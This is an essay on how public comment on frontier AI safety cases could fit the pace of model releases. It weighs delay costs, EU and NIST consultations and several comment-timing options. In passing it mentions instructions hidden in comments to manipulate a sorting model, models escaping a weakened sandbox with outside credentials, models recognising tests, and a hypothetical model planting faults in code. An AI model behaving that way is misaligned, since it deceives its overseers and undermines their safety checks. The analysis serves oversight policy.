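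Using AI to sort comments could also create a conflict of interest. If Anthropic used Claude to sort comments on a safety case for Claude, the model under review would influence which criticisms its developer read. A regulator could instead use several companies' models and compare the results. Commenters might also hide instructions to the sorting model in their text, so someone would have to test whether the model follows them.

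People can check a sorting system by reading a random sample of the comments it rejected. If they read 300 and find no significant objections, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected comments contain one. With 20,000 rejected comments, that could still leave almost 200 with significant objections unread. The developer or regulator should therefore also publish the rejected comments, so that their authors, or anyone with a better search tool, can point out what the system missed.

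## Can a comment period fit the pace of model releases?

A 60-day comment period before every release would be too slow for 2026, when developers often release their next model in less time than that. A comment process could keep up if it covered only the parts of a safety case that change slowly, or if developers answered comments on a fixed schedule without delaying most releases. A harder problem is that companies use new models internally before releasing them, so even a long comment period before release may start too late.

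### Sixty days from Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. A 60-day comment period that opened that day would have closed on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. If the company had then taken 30 days to reply, its replies would have appeared on 22 October. Even a process with 30 days for comments and 30 for replies would have ended on the day Opus 5.5 was released.

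Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 48 days after the company released Opus 5.5. To complete a 60-day comment period by then, Anthropic would have had to publish the safety case for the new models on 10 September, 12 days before it released Opus 5.5. It might not have had the final test results by that date.

Other developers were just as fast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and a day later Google released its third model in nine days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). From February 2024 to June 2026, the leading model on Epoch AI's capabilities index kept first place for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This figure measures how soon rivals overtake each other, not how often one company releases a model, but it explains why a developer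 would worry about waiting 60 days.

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November, the 322nd day of the year. If each had received a 60-day comment period, the average number open at any time would have been:

44 models × 60 days ÷ 322 days ≈ 8

Many of the 44 were smaller or cheaper versions, so a process that covered only the most capable models would take less work. The earlier estimate of about seven person-years of reviewer time was based on only 20 documents a year.

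Comments on a model can still be useful after its successor is released, because developers keep older models in service. Anthropic says it won't retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So a flaw that a biologist found in the safety case for Opus 5 in September would still have mattered in November.

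### What waiting would cost

A rough estimate of what a delay costs a developer is:

annual revenue × (days of delay ÷ 365) × the share of revenue that the new model would add

*AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. These are a commentator's figures, but they are good enough for an estimate. Anthropic would take in about $13.3 billion in 60 days, and most of that would continue during a delay because customers would keep paying for existing models. A 60-day delay would cost about $133 million if the new model added 1% to revenue, and $1.3 billion if it added 10%.

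Either figure is far more than the $20 million a year that the most thorough paid reviews considered earlier would cost, so delay would be the main expense. The true loss could be smaller, since some customers would buy later, or larger if they moved to a rival and stayed there. The loss would probably be smaller if every developer had to wait.

Delaying releases would also hurt users. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so a company spending $100,000 a month on the older model could save $20,000 a month for the same amount of text. A two-month delay would cost it $40,000. Delays would also affect security. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding security flaws. Mozilla would have found some of those flaws later if the release had been delayed.

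A delay can also keep people on a less safe model. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. However, the new models were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Part of the improvement might therefore come from recognising the test, and a commenter could reasonably ask how Anthropic ruled that out.

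### Is delay a benefit in itself?

Either speeding up institutions or slowing down AI companies could close the gap in pace between them. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On that view, some of the time a comment period takes is a benefit.

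Anthropic has since postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

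According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week delay weakens the claim that developers can't wait. Six weeks would have been enough for 30 days of comments and 12 days of replies. But Anthropic chose when to wait and spent the time on engineering. Waiting for comments would not by itself make a company any safer, so a compulsory delay is worth having mainly if the company has to act on what it learns.

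A comment period before release also wouldn't lengthen the interval between models if the developer trains its next model while people comment on the current one. Every model would simply come out 60 days later than planned. This limits the burden of a comment period, but it also means that one would do little to achieve the slower pace Amodei wants unless training or internal use had to wait as well.

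Waiting would also have a one-time effect on competition with China. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 60-day delay in releases would shorten that lead by between a sixth and a third for the models available to customers, though not necessarily for those used inside the companies.

Some critics don't want companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to entrusting Amodei with that power because Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the officials, saying that Amodei's plan has no check on the regulator and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar considers slowing AI down insufficient and wants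 to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Public comment would only partly answer Karpf's and Le Pogam's objections. It lets outsiders challenge the people in charge but not replace them, and large companies can comment too.

### Comment on general standards

People could comment once a year on a safety framework or a government standard that applies to many models. Two consultations on general AI documents suggest how long such a process takes and what it can change.

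The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, on 26 July 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI began with a seven-week open consultation, described in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act trustworthy general-purpose AI*, and then went through three drafts. Written comments on the first draft closed after only two weeks, according to BABL AI's *EU Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

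| Draft | Comments open | Days | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, first | 26 July to 9 September 2024 | 45 | Second draft in January 2025, with new appendices |
| NIST, second | 15 January to 15 March 2025 | 59 | No final version listed by December 2025 |
| EU code, first | 14 to 28 November 2024 | 14 | Second draft three weeks later, with a new structure |
| EU code, second | 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 | 27 | Third draft in March, with a shorter list of commitments |
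| EU code, third | 11 to 30 March 2025 | 19 | Final code on 10 July |

More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of NIST's misuse-risk guidelines, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The agency added appendices on model evaluation, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. It also gave more attention to openly available models and to companies other than the original developer.

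Two commenters said they had influenced the result. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the advocacy group's earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. The AI Alliance, an industry group, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Both groups had an interest in claiming credit, but NIST also said the comments had strengthened the guidelines. The guidelines then stalled. In December 2025, nine months after comments closed, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed them as in consultation.

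General guidelines can settle some questions before they come up for each model. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) concerns "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds to what people could already do. In the invented cyberattack case, a standard like this could specify whether to compare the model with a search engine or with older models. But the draft lets developers meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate", so a commenter might still have no firm rule to cite.

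Drafting the EU's code of practice involved far more people. More than 1,400 participated and sent over 1,600 responses on the three drafts, according to the AI Office's closing message in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. The independent experts leading the drafting had three weeks to deal with them, or about 17 a day. They focused on clarifying the text, adding essential details and adjusting duties to the size of the company.

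The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes further improvements to feedback. The draft had 16 commitments on safety and security for the most capable models, and two on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models.

The three comment periods on the European drafts add up to 60 days, yet almost eight months passed between the first draft and the final code. Most of that time went on meetings, reading and rewriting. The drafters missed their May deadline by two months, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Shortening a comment period therefore saves little time if many people respond and somebody has to consider their comments.

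Participation was also unequal. Companies that provide AI models had their own workshops with the drafters, though the other participants received the minutes. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, all the major technology companies took part and saw participation as a strategic way to shape the rules.

Eight months is acceptable for a document that will cover years of releases. But an annual consultation can't reveal that a developer misreported one model's score. Companies may also change their frameworks in the meantime. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months.

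### Comment on what changed

Much of a safety case could stay the same from one model to the next. The developer in the cyberattack case could publish its full argument once and take comments on it for 60 days. That argument would include its threshold, its method for choosing tasks and its reasons for considering the red team inventive enough. For each new model, the developer would publish only the changes, such as new scores or a new filter, and take comments on them for perhaps 14 days.

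The release of Fable 5.2 shows what people might say in those 14 days. Anthropic reported that its safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's and claimed they were just as robust. Fewer false alarms would explain both statements, but so would missing more harmful requests that the company's tests didn't detect. A commenter who saw only that change could ask how many harmful requests each version let through.

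The weakness of reviewing only the changes is that a new model can undermine a part of the argument that nobody has edited. If the new model recognises tests more often, the same score is weaker evidence. The same 60 cyber tasks might no longer be enough if the model can now search the web. The developer would therefore have to confirm that each old assumption still holds for the new model and explain why. Commenters should be able to object to these assumptions as well as to the listed changes. A full comment period every year or two would also help, because many small changes can add up to a different system.

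### A standing file with deadlines for replies

A standing file accepts comments indefinitely. The developer replies within 30 days, as reactor designers do in Britain, and must state in the next model's safety case which unresolved objections still apply.

A standing file suits people who need more time. A team that started reviewing Opus 5 at its release and took three months, as Google DeepMind's outside reviewers did, would have finished around 24 October, a month after Opus 5.5 came out. Its comments would have missed a 60-day deadline. With a standing file, Anthropic would have had to reply to the team by 23 November and say whether its objections also applied to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

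No release would have to wait, so the main burden would be staff time. But a company could release a model while a serious objection was still unanswered. A regulator could forbid releases while a reply was overdue, but rivals might then submit difficult objections just before a launch to delay it. Giving the developer the full 30 days to answer each objection would prevent most of these delays, since a reply to a comment submitted the week before a launch would not yet be overdue.

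### Reopening a decision after release

A regulator could also let a release go ahead, take comments for 60 days and keep the power to suspend the model or impose conditions. Commenters could then draw on evidence of how people use the model. Companies can withdraw models they run on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June.

But no one can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Chinese developer Baidu published the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of one of its new models in November. Comments can prevent harm from such a release only if they come before it. Even with a hosted model, an intruder may cause damage before the comment period ends.

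Officials may also hesitate to suspend a product that businesses have built into their work. The decision would need to cover successor models, or a developer could replace the model on day 48 and argue that the objections no longer mattered.

### A full comment period above a capability threshold

A legislature could reserve the full comment period for models above a threshold of dangerous capability. If one in ten of this year's 44 models had crossed it, there would have been four or five comment periods, with fewer than one open at a time on average. Amodei's principles would similarly let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if the models' safeguards don't match their capabilities.

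If only models above a capability threshold required public comment, someone would have to measure that capability, and a company facing a 60-day wait would have a reason to find its model just below the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help compare general progress across models, but it wouldn't show whether a particular model can help with phishing. A threshold would also exempt weaker models, even if a company gave them powerful tools or released them with poor safeguards.

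The wait would apply to the models for which an independent check is most valuable. Their safety cases would also contain the most dangerous details, so the public might have two months to study a heavily redacted document.

### Models that work before their release

All of these options start too late if they begin at public release. According to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, during pre-release testing the models helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices. Anthropic was therefore using the models for real work before the public could read about them.

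Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and lets its engineers use it that week. It publishes the safety case on 1 June, and a 60-day comment period ends on 31 July. By then the model has been in use inside the company for almost five months. In that time it could have helped build its successor and, if it was prone to planting faults in the company's code, it could have done that too. A longer wait before public release could even widen the gap between the company and everyone else, since only the company could use the model in the meantime.

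Amodei's waiting period is meant to address part of this problem. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. If a developer published its safety case at the start of a 90-day wait, the wait would leave 60 days for comments and 30 for replies before the model could help build the next one. Fourteen days would allow only a quick check of what had changed. During the wait, the developer could still use the model internally for other work, such as writing the company's ordinary software.

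Publishing a safety case this early would also reveal information about an unreleased model to competitors. A developer could publish the argument without the model's scores, or let embedded evaluators check the evidence while the public comments on the method.

Comments could come even earlier. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before using it internally. There would be no results to discuss before training, but the developer could publish the tests it plans to run and the scores that would make it stop. Somebody could then point out the missing phishing test before testing began, when adding it would be easy and wouldn't delay a release. Test plans change less between models than results do, so one comment period could cover several models.

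No developer appears to have tried any of these timings with a frontier safety case, so the entries in the table are inferences.

| Option | Does the release wait? | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 days before every release | Yes | Errors in a model's own safety case, before customers use it | Internal use; objections that take longer than 60 days to work out |
| Annual comment on standards or a framework | No | Weak thresholds and missing types of test, across many models | Wrong scores and faults in a particular model's safeguards |
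| Reusable argument, then comment on changes | About two weeks | New weaknesses, and old ones that affect every model | Assumptions that fail without any edit, unless the developer has to confirm them |
| Standing file with 30-day replies | No, unless a reply is overdue | Late and slow findings, and objections that carry over to later models | Harm that occurs before the reply |
| Comment after release, with power to reopen | No | Problems that appear only in real use | Damage already done, and models that people have downloaded |
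| Full period above a capability threshold | Yes, for a few models | Errors in the safety cases with the highest stakes | Models that a company wrongly places below the threshold, and internal use |
| Comment on the test plan before training | No, if it finishes before training ends | Missing tests and weak stopping rules, before internal use begins | Everything that depends on the results |
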